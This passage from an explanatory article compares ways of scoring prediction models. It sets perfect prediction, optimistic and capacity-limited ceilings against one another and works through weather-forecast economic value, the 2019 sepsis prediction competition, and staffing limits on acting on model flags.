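A high share achieved is no evidence that the model is good, because the model's errors affect both the numerator and the denominator. Suppose the software picked 200 of the 1,000 patients at random. On average 20 would be cases and 180 would not, so treating all of them would gain 20 × 10 − 180 = 20 units. If the staff treated 190 of the 200, they would gain 19 units on average and the share achieved would be 95 per cent. That share would reflect only how closely the staff followed the software's selections. Measured against perfect prediction, the same 19 units would score 1.9 per cent.

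Even so, the optimistic ceiling is the right one for a hospital that already has a model and is working out how to use it. The hospital could recover the 340 units between the achieved and the optimistic gain through staffing, scheduling or better alerts. Clinic managers cannot recover the other 320 units, which separate the optimistic gain from the perfect one, so counting them against the clinic would be unfair.

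Some of those 320 units may still be easy to recover. Kerr and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts twice everyone's real risk. With a threshold of 6 per cent, it also flags people whose real risk is between 3 and 6 per cent. The optimistic case includes the needless treatments that result, because it uses the model's predictions unchanged. Recalibrating the predictions would remove these treatments and raise the ceiling without a new model.

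The model without limits can also be an optimistic best case because it would be very expensive to achieve. In data that Kerr and colleagues simulated for prostate cancer, using a model with a threshold of 20 per cent would send about 746 of every 1,000 men for a biopsy, of whom about 328 would have cancer. A clinic that achieves a low share of such a model's possible benefit might have no realistic way to raise it much.

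Perfect prediction is the more useful ceiling before a model exists. Callahan and colleagues allow the first stage of a Stanford assessment to begin when a model is only a defined task, so there are no flags yet from which to compute an optimistic case. *Many happy returns* (2024), a study of how hospital blood banks issue platelets, first simulated the predictions of hypothetical models of varying quality. Getting access to hospital data takes a lot of work, and there is little point in building a real model if even a perfect one would not make an appreciable difference.

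Perfect prediction also gives all models the same ceiling, as long as the patients and the utilities are the same. A model that scores 68 per cent on this scale is therefore better than one that scores 60 per cent. The optimistic ceiling depends on the model, so scores measured against it cannot be compared in this way.

### When the outcome has not happened yet

Perfect prediction may be a ceiling that no model can reach. *Risk Predictions*, a textbook chapter on a University of California, San Francisco, course site, explains this by comparing a patient's outcome to a spinning needle. In diagnosis, the needle has already stopped. The patient either has the disease or does not, and a good enough test can find out which. In prediction, the needle has not yet spun, so a model can at most estimate how much of the dial is red, meaning how likely the outcome is. The chapter gives the highest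 obtainable AUROC as 1 for diagnosis and "almost always" below 1 for prediction. Another version of the chapter adds that a prediction can be perfect only by chance, usually in a small sample.

By this reasoning, 100 per cent is a meaningful target for a model that detects peripheral artery disease or malignant tumours, because the disease is already present. It is much less meaningful for a model that predicts death within a year, like the one used for advance care planning.

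Suppose that, in the invented example, each patient the model flags has a 40 per cent chance of the event, each of the others has a 2.5 per cent chance, and luck decides the rest. The model then already uses all the information that could help predict the event. No other model could gain more than 680 units on average, so if 100 per cent means perfect prediction, the highest possible average score is 68 per cent.

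Suppose instead that the 20 missed cases share a feature that the model doesn't use, such as an abnormal result on a test that nobody ordered. A better model could find them and achieve part of the remaining 32 per cent. The table of outcomes is the same in both situations, so an analyst cannot tell from it how much a better model could improve the score.

More data might help settle the matter, but only for now. *Risk Predictions* calls the events that decide an outcome "seemingly" random because science has since explained some that looked random 200 years ago. Kerr and colleagues point out that a doctor can estimate a woman's five-year risk of breast cancer from her age, her genes or both, and that all three are well-defined risks, though the numbers differ. The best attainable score therefore depends on what the hospital measures. It is safest to treat the gap between optimistic and perfect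 utility as the most that better prediction could add, which models may never achieve.

### Making the best use of limited places

Another option is to keep the staff limit and set 100 per cent at the most benefit the available places could give. The invented hospital has 100 places and 100 cases. If every place went to a case, it would gain 1,000 units, the same as under perfect prediction without limits, but only because the number of places happens to equal the number of cases. With 50 places, it could gain at most 500 units.

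| | No limits | 100 places | 50 places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain with the model, places filled at random from its flags | 680 | 340 | 170 |
| Gain from the best use of the places | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Share achieved (optimistic ceiling) | 100% | 50% | 25% |
| Share of perfect prediction without limits | 68% | 34% | 17% |
| Share of the best use of the places | 68% | 34% | 34% |

When the hospital goes from 100 places to 50, the other two percentages halve, but the share of the best use stays at 34 per cent, because each place still yields an average of 3.4 units out of a possible 10. *Many happy returns* uses its perfect model in essentially this way, running it inside the simulated workflow with the workflow's limits in place.

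This ceiling is arguably the fairest of the three for the manager of a clinic with a fixed budget, who could not exceed it without more money. But it could badly mislead whoever sets the budget, because a hospital with only one place would score 100 per cent if that place went to a real case, even while 99 other cases went untreated.

The best use is also harder to define if some cases gain more from treatment than others. Kerr and colleagues stress that net benefit assumes every case gains the same amount. If half of the cases gained 15 units each and the other half 5, the best use of 50 places would be worth 750 units, not 500, and finding it would require knowing who benefits most as well as who is a case.

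It also requires hindsight. *An optimisation framework for resource allocation in palliative and end-of-life care* demonstrates a method for planning services around the month each patient dies, using synthetic data in which that month is known. According to the study, real planners do not have this information and would have to work from forecasts. Any saving found this way is therefore an upper limit on what planning could achieve, and a real service should expect to save less.

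A version without hindsight is possible if the analyst keeps the model's errors as well as the staff limit, and changes only who gets the places. Suppose that the 100 flagged patients with the highest predicted risks include 60 cases. Treating those 100 first would gain 60 × 10 − 40 = 560 units, so a hospital that fills its places at random gets 340 ÷ 560, or 61 per cent, of what it could get with the same staff and the same model. The share of the perfect benefit then splits into three parts:

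340 ÷ 1,000 = (340 ÷ 560) × (560 ÷ 680) × (680 ÷ 1,000)

or 34 per cent = 61 per cent × 82 per cent × 68 per cent. Of the 660 units that separate the hospital from perfect prediction, it loses 320 to the model's errors, 120 to the shortage of places and 220 to filling those places at random. It could get the 220 back by treating patients in order of predicted risk.

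## What happened when weather forecasts and sepsis alarms were scored on such a scale?

Meteorologists have scored forecasts against perfect prediction since the 1990s. The organisers of a 2019 competition did the same for algorithms that predict sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Neither score includes a limit on staff, so both measure what a forecast or an alarm would be worth to someone who always acted on it.

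### Paying to avoid a loss

Meteorologists describe the decision with the *cost-loss model*, in which a user can either pay a cost C to protect against an event such as a flood, or pay nothing and lose L if the event happens. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI forecasting model from Google DeepMind, traces the cost-loss model back to 1952.

| | No event | Event |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0 | L |
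| Protection | C | C |

The user should protect whenever the probability of the event is greater than C ÷ L, which is the same as the treatment threshold. Protecting gains L − C if the event happens and loses C if it does not, so B = L − C, H = C, and the threshold H ÷ (H + B) equals C ÷ L.

*GenCast* gives the example of a heatwave for which relief supplies would cost a twentieth as much as the harm to an unprepared population. If the supplies would prevent all of that harm, a city should stock them whenever the probability of the heatwave is above 5 per cent.

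### Relative economic value

David Richardson of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) applied the model to his centre's forecasts in *Skill and relative economic value of the ECMWF Ensemble Prediction System* (1998), and published a journal article with the same title in 2000. *Relative economic value* is what a user saves by following the forecast instead of the better of two fixed policies, always protecting and never protecting, as a share of what a perfect forecast would save:

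relative economic value = (E_default − E_forecast) ÷ (E_default − E_perfect)

Each E is the average expense of a policy. Like the share achieved, the score depends only on the ratio of the values, here C/L.

The invented example works for weather if the 1,000 patients become 1,000 days, 100 of them with a flood. A gain of 10 and a loss of 1 correspond to C = 1 and L = 11.

| Policy | Days protected | Floods without protection | Total expense |
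|---|---|---|---|
| Never protect | 0 | 100 | 1,100 |
| Always protect | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Follow the forecast | 200 | 20 | 420 |
| Perfect forecast | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The forecast saves 580 units compared with always protecting, and a perfect forecast would save 900, so the relative economic value is 64 per cent. The invented model's relative utility is also 64 per cent, and the two measures always agree. Any policy's expense equals the expense of never protecting minus the policy's gain over treating nobody, which is TP × B − FP × H. Following the forecast, for example, has an expense of 1,100 − 680 = 420. Subtracting one policy's expense from another's cancels the 1,100 and leaves the difference between their gains, so the ratio of the two savings is the formula for relative utility.

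Speaker recognition software, which decides whether a recording contains a particular person's voice, is scored in a closely related way. In its 1999 evaluation plan, NIST, the US standards institute, set a penalty of 10 for missing that person and 1 for accepting somebody else, and assumed a 1 per cent chance that the person was the speaker. The average penalty is then 10 × 0.01 = 0.10 for rejecting every recording and 0.99 for accepting every recording. Dividing a system's average penalty by 0.10, the lower of the two, gives its normalised detection cost, which is 0 for a perfect system and 1 for one no better than rejecting every recording. Relative utility is 1 minus this figure. A system that missed the right person 10 per cent of the time and accepted the wrong one 2 per cent of the time would have a normalised detection cost of about 0.30, and so a relative utility of about 70 per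 cent. NIST (2018) still used a weighted sum of the same two error rates.

### One forecast, many users

A hospital may be able to use one threshold, but the same weather forecast goes to farmers, airlines and power companies, whose C/L ratios can differ widely. The next table shows what the invented forecast, with the same 200 warnings, is worth to different users.

| C/L | Better default | Relative economic value |
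|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Always protect | −133% |
| 0.025 | Always protect | 0% |
| 0.05 | Always protect | 44% |
| 0.10 | Both equal | 67% |
| 0.20 | Never protect | 50% |
| 0.40 | Never protect | 0% |
| 0.50 | Never protect | −40% |

The forecast is worth following for users with a C/L between 0.025 and 0.40. These limits come from Hoessly's two checks, because floods occur on 2.5 per cent of days without a warning and on 40 per cent of days with one.

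*Seamless prediction of high-impact weather events* (2023) notes that the value always peaks for the user whose C/L equals the event rate, here 10 per cent. The peak equals the Youden index, which meteorologists call the Kuipers skill score. In an ECMWF newsletter article, Richardson used this score to rate temperature forecasts for Europe in January and February 1998, then asked how it relates to economic value. The score is the value for the user who benefits most, and all other users get a smaller share.

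More users benefit if the forecast gives a probability, because each can choose a different cut-off for acting. Forecasters can estimate the probability from an *ensemble*, a set of slightly different forecasts, as the proportion that predict the event. A user with a low C/L can then take precautions when 1 forecast in 50 predicts a flood, while a user with a high C/L can wait until 40 do. In the cost-loss model, probabilities are therefore more useful than a ready-made yes or no, even to people who have to make yes-or-no decisions. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* describes a common belief that they are no use to such people.

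### How AI forecasts have scored

*GenCast* compared its model with ENS, ECMWF's conventional ensemble, on the weather of 2019. For heat so extreme that a given place has it about once in seven years, GenCast's relative economic value one day ahead was 1.9 times that of ENS for a user with a C/L of 0.05. For tropical cyclones and a C/L of 0.01, GenCast's value was higher than that of ENS by 11 per cent one day ahead, 38 per cent at three days and 106 per cent at five.

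Ratios like these show which system is better but not how much either is worth. A value 1.9 times as high could mean a rise from 5 to 9.5 per cent of the possible saving, or from 40 to 76 per cent. The growing lead on cyclones probably owes something to the falling value of ENS at longer range, which makes any given difference look larger. (Pooling places with different climates can also inflate the value of both systems.)

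The researchers also chose the cut-offs in hindsight, trying every possible cut-off on the test data for each C/L and keeping the one with the highest value. The options included always protecting and never protecting, so the score could not fall below zero. They did this because ensembles are rarely well calibrated, and they wanted to know how valuable a forecast could be after recalibration. A real user has to choose the cut-off in advance. If every probability were half what it should be, the hindsight score would not change, but a user who trusted the probabilities would protect too rarely.

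Newer AI models have since overtaken GenCast. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) presented its successor, FGN, which was more accurate than GenCast on a wide range of measures for 2023 weather and predicted extremes at least as well. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) tested another model, GEM-2, on nearly five years of weather up to June 2025. Its economic value was competitive with FGN's and higher than that of ENS for most variables.

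All the models in that comparison had less value at longer range. They also gave little or no value to users with a C/L below 0.01 for rain, wind speed and high-altitude pressure patterns. Unless the event is very rare, such a user should protect by default and skip protection only when the risk is below 1 per cent. An ensemble of 50 forecasts is too coarse for this because the lowest probability it can give above zero is 2 per cent, and that may partly explain the models' poor results. This matters in practice because, according to *GenCast*, users preparing for severe weather typically have a C/L of roughly 0.01 to 0.2.

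*Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) compared an AI ensemble with a single AI forecast. The events were temperatures and wind speeds in the top or bottom tenth for each place. The next table gives the peak of each value curve.

| Event | Days ahead | Single forecast | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusually high or low temperature | 1 | 47% | 68–71% |
| Unusually high or low temperature | 10 | 4–5% | 26–27% |
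| Unusually strong wind | 1 | 23% | 34% |
| Unusually light wind | 1 | 7% | 14% |

Neither forecast had any value for strong wind from day 7 or for light wind from day 5.

The peak values don't measure how many users benefit. In the study's main comparison, which used forecasts made one day ahead, the single forecast had value only for users with a C/L between about 0.06 and 0.56, while the ensemble had value from 0.01 to 0.89. A city with a C/L of 0.05, like the one in the heatwave example, would have gained nothing from the single forecast.

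Comparing forecasts by their peak value alone, rather than by the whole curve, can lead some users to choose the wrong one. For strong wind one day ahead, the ensemble had value for a C/L from 0.04 to 0.25 and the single forecast from 0.08 to 0.28. The ensemble had the higher peak, but a user with a C/L of 0.27 would have done better with the single forecast.

Each curve covers only one kind of event. *MW-Nowcast* (2026), which forecasts extreme rain up to six hours ahead, calculates relative economic value separately for each region, lead time and rainfall rate, so a user has to find the right curve before reading off the value for a particular C/L.

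### The sepsis competition

PhysioNet, which shares medical data for research, holds an annual competition with the conference Computing in Cardiology. The 2019 task was to predict sepsis in intensive care. *Early Prediction of Sepsis From Clinical Data* (Reyna, Josef and colleagues, 2020) is the organisers' account. They published the records of 40,336 patients from two US hospital systems, Beth Israel Deaconess (hospital A) and Emory (hospital B). They kept back more than 22,000 other records for testing, some from a third, unnamed system (hospital C) whose data no entrant had seen.

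For every hour of a patient's stay, an algorithm had to decide whether to raise an alarm, using only past and current values of up to 40 measurements, such as heart rate and white blood cell count. The organisers wanted alarms 6 to 12 hours before the onset of sepsis, so the value of an alarm depended on its timing.

| Patient and hour | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, more than 12 hours before onset | Small penalty | 0 |
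| Sepsis, 12 to 6 hours before onset | Reward, rising to 1 | 0 |
| Sepsis, 6 hours before to 3 hours after onset | Reward, falling from 1 | Penalty, growing to 2 |
| No sepsis, any hour | Small penalty | 0 |

The penalty for a false alarm is small, but it applies every hour, and most patients never develop sepsis. If the penalty were 0.05 units an hour, a false alarm lasting a whole day would subtract 1.2 units from the score, more than a correct alarm could add in its best hour.

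The organisers added up the units over all patients and hours, then put the total on a scale. PhysioNet's *Early Prediction of Sepsis from Clinical Data* (2019) gives the formula:

normalised score = (U_total − U_no predictions) ÷ (U_optimal − U_no predictions)

An algorithm that never raises an alarm scores 0, and one that raises the best possible alarms scores 1. Before rescaling, the utility of never raising an alarm, U_no predictions, is below zero because the rule penalises missed cases. The score resembles standardised net benefit but also accounts for the timing of each alarm. Unlike relative economic value, it always uses doing nothing as the baseline, even when raising an alarm for everybody would be better.

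To score 1, an algorithm would have to start its alarms about 12 hours before each onset of sepsis and never raise one for anybody else. Some of the gap between a real score and 1 therefore probably can't be closed.

### A good score at two hospitals and a loss at the third

The competition drew 853 entries from 104 teams, and the organisers could score a final algorithm from 88 of those teams. Reyna and Clifford (2020), in *Voting of predictive models for clinical outcomes*, list all 88 results. The table shows the top five, the entry that did best at hospital C, and a simple regression model the organisers supplied as an example.

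| Entry | Overall | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st (Morrill and others) | 0.360 | 0.433 | 0.434 | −0.123 |
| 2nd (Du and others) | 0.345 | 0.409 | 0.396 | −0.042 |
| 3rd (Zabihi and others) | 0.339 | 0.422 | 0.395 | −0.146 |
| 4th (Li and others) | 0.337 | 0.420 | 0.401 | −0.156 |
| 5th (Singh and others) | 0.337 | 0.401 | 0.407 | −0.094 |
| Organisers' example | 0.159 | 0.220 | 0.099 | 0.044 |
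| Best at hospital C | 0.155 | 0.156 | 0.136 | 0.193 |

The winning algorithm achieved 43 per cent of the possible benefit at each of the two hospitals whose data its developers had seen. At hospital C, whose data they had not seen, it scored below zero, so by the organisers' values using it was worse than using no algorithm. An unofficial entry with a slightly higher overall score, 0.364, also scored below zero there. Of the 88 entries, 74 scored below zero at hospital C, 12 scored above zero, and 2 scored exactly zero at all three hospitals. The lowest score was −2.307, a loss more than twice the gain from perfect alarms.

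The organisers ran the algorithms on old records and no doctor saw the alarms, so a score below zero does not mean that an algorithm hurt anyone. Doctors had treated these patients without the algorithms, and the organisers set the time of onset partly by when the doctors ordered antibiotics and blood cultures. A score of zero therefore represents ordinary care without an algorithm, not untreated sepsis. The penalties for false alarms represent wasted attention, overuse of antibiotics and loss of trust in the alarms, and their size is a judgement. Reyna and colleagues note that a hospital could choose other values. A lighter penalty would raise the scores of algorithms that produce many false alarms.

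The overall score hides most of the loss at hospital C because it pools the patients from all three hospitals before dividing. Each hospital therefore counts in proportion to the benefit that perfect alarms would bring there, and the winner's four scores imply that hospital C had only about 13 per cent of the weight. If the winning algorithm had raised no alarms at hospital C, its overall score would have risen from 0.360 to about 0.376.

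For some teams, scores on the published records were an even worse guide to performance on hidden ones. An entry called Py scored 0.756 on the published records from hospital A but 0.022 on the hidden records from the same hospital. It had evidently learned details of particular patients that did not help with new ones. Such overfitting cannot explain the winner's result, since the winner did well on hidden patients at both A and B.

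A badly placed cut-off is a more likely explanation. Reyna and colleagues compared how the entries ranked at different hospitals. The order at hospitals A and C was almost the same by AUROC, which ignores the cut-off (rank correlation 0.938), but the ranks by normalised score were almost uncorrelated (−0.033). This would be expected if the better algorithms could still tell the sicker patients from the rest, but a cut-off chosen for hospitals A and B produced too many false alarms at C. However, the correlations only compare teams, so they do not show that any algorithm ranked patients as well at C as at A.

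An experiment by Reyna and Clifford also points towards false alarms. They combined the entries into one algorithm that raised an alarm when enough of them voted for it. At hospitals A and B, where they expected the algorithms to work well, they required at least half of the votes. At hospital C they required all but one. They chose this stricter rule without using the scores from hospital C, and the combined algorithm did modestly better than the individual entries at all three hospitals. The improvement was limited because the algorithms tended to make the same mistakes at C, and voting cannot correct a mistake that nearly all of them make.

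Reyna and Clifford warn that patients and clinical practice at hospital C may have been so different that no algorithm could have done well without data from there. They acknowledge that some entries scored above zero at C, but call those entries weak in general. The best entry at C was indeed weak elsewhere, achieving only about 15 per cent of the possible benefit at A and B. The description fits the entry RadAsadi less well, since it scored 0.382 at A, 0.335 at B and 0.048 at C. Its overall score of 0.323 was not far behind the winner's, and a hospital that could not first test an algorithm on its own records might reasonably have preferred it to the winner.

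## How much benefit is lost when staff can act on only some of the flags?

The sepsis competition rewarded every well-timed alarm, as if a doctor were always free to respond. But if a hospital has only three free intensive-care beds, correctly flagging a fourth patient who needs a bed does not help that patient. Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, show how to calculate realised net benefit, which is the net benefit that remains under such a limit, before anyone uses the model to guide care. A hospital can then avoid projects in which shortages would remove most of the benefit.

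Having only three beds is an *absolute constraint*, because the hospital cannot exceed that number. The limit of one advance care planning conversation a day is another. A *relative constraint* is a limit the hospital can exceed by giving up something else, for instance by converting surgical beds to intensive care for patients at very high risk. In Singh and colleagues' four case studies of a hypothetical model for intensive-care admission, the absolute constraint reduced the net benefit. Converting surgical beds recovered some of the lost benefit, but each false positive carried a higher penalty.

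### Filling a fixed number of places

Suppose a model flags F of N people and the staff have K places. If F is no larger than K, nothing is lost. If F is larger and the staff choose among the flagged people at random, they treat the same mix of cases and non-cases as before, only fewer of each, so on average

realised net benefit = net benefit × K ÷ F

The share achieved is then simply K ÷ F, which for the invented hospital is the familiar 50 per cent.

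If the staff take the highest predicted risks first, the mix changes. Write TP_K and FP_K for the numbers of cases and non-cases among the K highest risks. Then

realised net benefit = TP_K ÷ N − (FP_K ÷ N) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

With 60 cases among the invented hospital's 100 highest-risk patients, this is 0.060 − 0.040 × 0.1 = 0.056, which is 82 per cent of the optimistic 0.068, as before. The weight on false positives stays at a tenth because a needless treatment does a patient the same harm however many places there are.

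Order matters this much because a good model concentrates the cases at the top of its list. *Calibrated early-warning models with fairness auditing and selective prediction* describes a model that predicts which of 4,359 students will withdraw from a course. If advisers contacted only the tenth of students with the highest predicted risk, 83 per cent of those contacted would be students who did withdraw. The study's figures for larger budgets imply proportions of about 50 per cent in the second tenth and 33 per cent in the third.

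Many services nevertheless fill their places more or less at random. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) mentions that ranking is impractical with online booking and first-come, first-served queues, and that some services consider it unfair to treat one request as more deserving than another. Staff also need to see the predictions together to rank them. In the artery-disease workflow that APLUS simulates, nurses receive all of a day's predictions at once and can start with the highest, but each doctor decides on an alert as it arrives, without knowing who else has been flagged.

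Treating the highest-risk cases first is best only if every case gains about the same from treatment. Levis and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Intervention effects based on potential benefit*, show that a service with limited capacity does best by ranking people by how much better off they would be with the best treatment than with whatever they would otherwise get. A patient at very high risk who would have sought treatment anyway would rank low.

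### Exceeding the limit at a price

Suppose the invented hospital can convert 100 surgical places, and that treating a non-case in one of them loses 2 units instead of 1, because a surgical patient has to wait. The treatment threshold for a converted place is then 2 ÷ (2 + 10), or about 17 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for an ordinary place. A patient with a 12 per cent risk should get an ordinary place if one is free, but not a converted one.

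Singh and colleagues report that accounting for the constraint changes the best way to allocate intensive-care beds. One reason is that flagged patients differ in risk. In the invented example, the 100 higher-risk patients among the 200 flagged include 60 cases, and the other 100 include 20.

| Who gets which place | Total gain | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risks in ordinary places, nobody else treated | 560 | 82% |
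| Higher risks in ordinary places, lower risks in converted ones | 600 | 88% |
| Higher risks in converted places, lower risks in ordinary ones | 640 | 94% |
| Ordinary places for everyone flagged | 680 | 100% |

The hospital should use the converted places for the patients at highest risk and the ordinary places for the rest. Treating a non-case causes a larger loss in a converted place, and the highest-risk patients are the least likely to be non-cases. If the loss in a converted place were 3 units per non-case, converting places for the lower-risk group would lose 40 units, while converting them for the higher-risk group would still bring the total to 600.

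This reversal depends on counting the extra loss only for non-cases. A surgical patient who has to wait may well lose just as much when the person in the bed needs it. If the extra loss of 1 unit applied to every converted place, whoever was in it, the total would be 580 units under either arrangement.

### A limit that always binds sets its own cut-off

When there are always more flags than places and staff work down the list from the highest predicted risk, the hospital's official cut-off doesn't affect who gets a place. Lowering it only flags more people whom staff won't reach. The effective cut-off is the predicted risk of the last person to get a place.

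If staff choose at random which flagged patients to treat, the official cut-off strongly affects the benefit. If the invented hospital raised it until the model flagged only 100 patients, staff would treat the same 60 cases and 40 non-cases as if they had ranked the whole list. The hospital would then gain 560 units instead of 340.

Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, simulate a limit of this kind in lung-cancer screening. Programmes in the UK and the US offer a scan to people whose six-year risk is at least 1.5 per cent, and at that threshold the researchers' models flagged just under 5 per cent of about 480,000 people. A programme with scans for only 3 or 1 per cent has to raise the cut-off, but not necessarily by the same amount for everyone. The researchers compared the best available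 combinations of one cut-off for the most deprived fifth of people and another for the rest. With scans for 3 per cent, the choice of combination changed the overall result by the equivalent of at most 0.8 lung cancers avoided per 10,000 people, but changed the result for the most deprived fifth by 4.2 per 10,000. The programme could therefore choose which group bore more of the shortage with little effect on the overall benefit.

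A binding limit also simplifies the comparison of models. If exactly K people get treated, every place that does not go to a case goes to a non-case, so with B and H again standing for a case's gain and a non-case's loss,

total gain = TP × B − (K − TP) × H = TP × (B + H) − K × H

Only TP depends on the model. Whichever model puts more cases among its K highest risks is better, whatever the ratio of H to B, and people who disagree about the treatment threshold can still agree on the model. Calibration matters much less too. If every predicted risk were twice what it should be, the same K people would be at the top. (The hospital would still need accurate risks to tell whether the last of them was worth treating.)

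When there are only 100 places, how a model ranks people below the top 100 doesn't affect the benefit. Suppose a rival to the invented model finds 90 cases among its 200 highest risks instead of 80, but only 50 among its top 100 instead of 60. The rival gains more than the invented model when places are unlimited (90 × 10 − 110 = 790 units against 680), but less when there are 100 places (450 units against 560).

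The AUROC measures the whole ranking, so the model with the higher AUROC can be the worse choice when staff can act on only some of the flags. In a simulation based on data from a sepsis warning system at eight NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals, Chan and colleagues found that a model with an AUROC of 0.806 could perform up to 22.8 per cent better than one with 0.826, even with each at its own best cut-off. They propose an "operational AUC", which measures a model only over the cut-offs the service would use. Such a reversal can happen only if the two models' ROC curves cross, and when the difference in AUROC is larger, the higher figure often does indicate the better model. *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support* compared two models of hospital readmission with AUROCs of 0.854 and 0.728. The provider saw about the same number of patients with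 either model, but the one with the higher AUROC identified many more who would have been readmitted.

A more direct approach is to report what a model finds when staff can review only a stated share of patients. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements do not measurably improve* does this for a model that predicts death within 30 days among intensive-care patients. If staff reviewed the 10 in every 100 patients whom the model ranks highest, they would reach 52 per cent of those who die, and about 55 per cent of the patients they reviewed would die. To reach 90 per cent of those who die, they would have to review 37 in every 100, and only 26 per cent of those patients would die. In a large set of records from other hospitals, reviewing 10 in 100 reached only 34 per cent of those who died. A hospital should therefore check what share of deaths among its own patients occur in those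 the model ranks highest.

### Two heart-risk models with the same budget

*A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models* (Rapsomaniki, White and colleagues, 2011) used data on 171,175 people in 53 studies to compare two models that predict a first heart attack, stroke or similar event within ten years. The simple model used age, year of birth, sex and region, and the fuller one added blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking.

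UK guidelines at the time recommended statins, which lower cholesterol, from a ten-year risk of 20 per cent. At that cut-off the fuller model selected more people for treatment than the simple one, so part of its advantage might have come from spending more on drugs. The researchers also compared the models under a fixed budget, by raising the fuller model's cut-off to 20.96 per cent so that it selected the same number of people as the simple model did at 20 per cent.

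The next table gives the results per 1,000 people screened. Benefit and cost are both in years of life free of cardiovascular events. The cost of treatment is converted into that unit so that it equals the benefit for a person at the 20 per cent threshold.

| | Simple model, cut-off 20% | Fuller model, cut-off 20% | Fuller model, same budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| People treated | 51.6 | 58.3 | 51.6 |
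| Ten-year risk among them | 26.5% | 28.2% | 29.1% |
| Benefit | 11.51 | 14.14 | 12.83 |
| Cost of treatment | 9.92 | 11.10 | 9.78 |
| Net benefit | 1.58 | 3.04 | 3.04 |

With the same number of people on statins, the fuller model had nearly twice the net benefit. This difference does not depend on how heavily the downsides of treatment are weighted, because they are almost the same under both models.

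The last two columns also show that a mild shortage can have little effect on net benefit. Under the budget, 6.7 fewer people per 1,000 were treated, more than a tenth of those the fuller model had selected, and the net benefit stayed at 3.04. The people left out had predicted risks between 20 and 20.96 per cent, where the benefits and drawbacks of treatment are nearly equal. Turning away the same number at random would have reduced the net benefit to about 3.04 × 51.6 ÷ 58.3 = 2.69, a share achieved of 89 per cent. A severe shortage reduces net benefit much more under either rule, because it also excludes people well above the threshold.

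Rapsomaniki and colleagues chose these two models because nobody doubted that the fuller one was better, and they wanted to test whether their method would show this. They assumed that everyone prescribed a statin takes it for ten years, and left out the cost of measuring blood pressure and cholesterol. The method can therefore show that the fuller model makes better use of a fixed number of prescriptions, but not that the extra measurements are worth paying for.

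### When flagged people may not respond

All of this assumes that every free place is filled. In many services, though, a flag only prompts someone to ask for help or a doctor to offer it. In an example from Chan and colleagues, an algorithm perfectly ranks 100 people whose chances of needing the service are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Each person asks for the service with probability 0.6 if flagged and 0.1 if not. When requests exceed places, the service chooses among the requests at random. These assumptions imply the following average numbers of cases served, ignoring chance variation in the number of requests.

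| Places | People flagged | Requests | Cases served |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Top 40% | 30 | 21 |
| 40 | Top 60% | 40 | 26 |
| 10 | Nobody | 10 | 5 |
| 10 | Top 30% | 25 | 7.1 |
| 10 | Top 40% | 30 | 7.0 |

With 40 places, flagging the top 40 per cent leaves ten places empty, so the service should flag more people. With 10 places, the best policy is to flag the top 30 per cent, even though this produces far more requests than the service can meet. If the service flagged nobody, requests would exactly match the 10 places, but half of the people served would not need the service. Requests from flagged people are useful even when most go unmet, because those that are met fill places that might otherwise go to people who need the service less.

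The exact cut-off hardly matters in the last two rows, where the difference is a tenth of a case. The rows count only the cases served, so the only downside of treating a non-case is the place it takes up. If the treatment were harmful or expensive, the best cut-off would be higher. The choice mattered more in Chan and colleagues' sepsis simulation, where commonly used cut-offs achieved up to 40 per cent less than the best one.

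A service can also lose more from a lack of requests than from a lack of staff. *Quantifying the Impact of Capacity Constraints in Economic Evaluations* converted health gains into money and estimated the yearly loss from each of several obstacles to a precision-medicine programme. The estimated loss was about £809,000 from a shortage of laboratory staff and about £4.9 million from a lack of awareness in commissioning, the process of deciding which services to buy.

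### Enough places on average

A hospital that expects three flags a day might provide three places a day and assume that it can act on every flag. But flags do not arrive evenly. If they arrive independently of one another, the number in a day follows a Poisson distribution. With a mean of three, there will be no flags on 5 per cent of days, one on 15 per cent, two on 22 per cent, and three or more on 58 per cent. If the staff can treat three patients a day and an unserved flag lapses overnight, the average number treated is

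0.149 × 1 + 0.224 × 2 + 0.577 × 3 = 2.33

or 78 per cent of the flags. The staff have spare places on 42 per cent of days and too few on 35 per cent, and they cannot use Monday's empty place for Thursday's extra patient.

A fourth daily place would raise the share of flags acted on to 89 per cent, and a fifth would raise it to 96 per cent. Sharing staff also helps, because busy days in one ward coincide with quiet days in another. Ten such wards with 30 shared places would act on 93 per cent of their flags without extra staff. The single ward's figure of 78 per cent would be lower if flags came in clusters, for example after a weekend. It would be higher if patients could wait for a quieter day, but the analyst would then have to simulate the queue.

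Uneven arrivals also make ranking less effective. Suppose the invented hospital's 200 flags arrive at random over 100 days, averaging two a day, and it has one place available each day, 100 in total. Suppose also that staff can tell only whether a patient is in the higher-risk half of the flags, where 60 per cent are cases, or the lower-risk half, where 20 per cent are.

| How the places go | Patients treated | Total gain | Share achieved |
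|---|---|---|---|
| Highest risks on the whole list | 100 | 560 | 82% |
| At random from the whole list | 100 | 340 | 50% |
| One a day, to the highest risk that day | 86 | 382 | 56% |
| One a day, at random among that day's flags | 86 | 294 | 43% |

No patient is flagged on about 14 of the 100 days, so the places on those days go unused. On the other days, ranking helps only when a higher-risk and a lower-risk patient arrive on the same day. If two higher-risk patients arrive on the same day, one goes untreated, while a lower-risk patient who arrives alone the next day gets a place. The hospital could achieve 82 per cent only if all 200 patients could wait until it had seen the whole list.

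## What did the advance care planning study at Stanford find?

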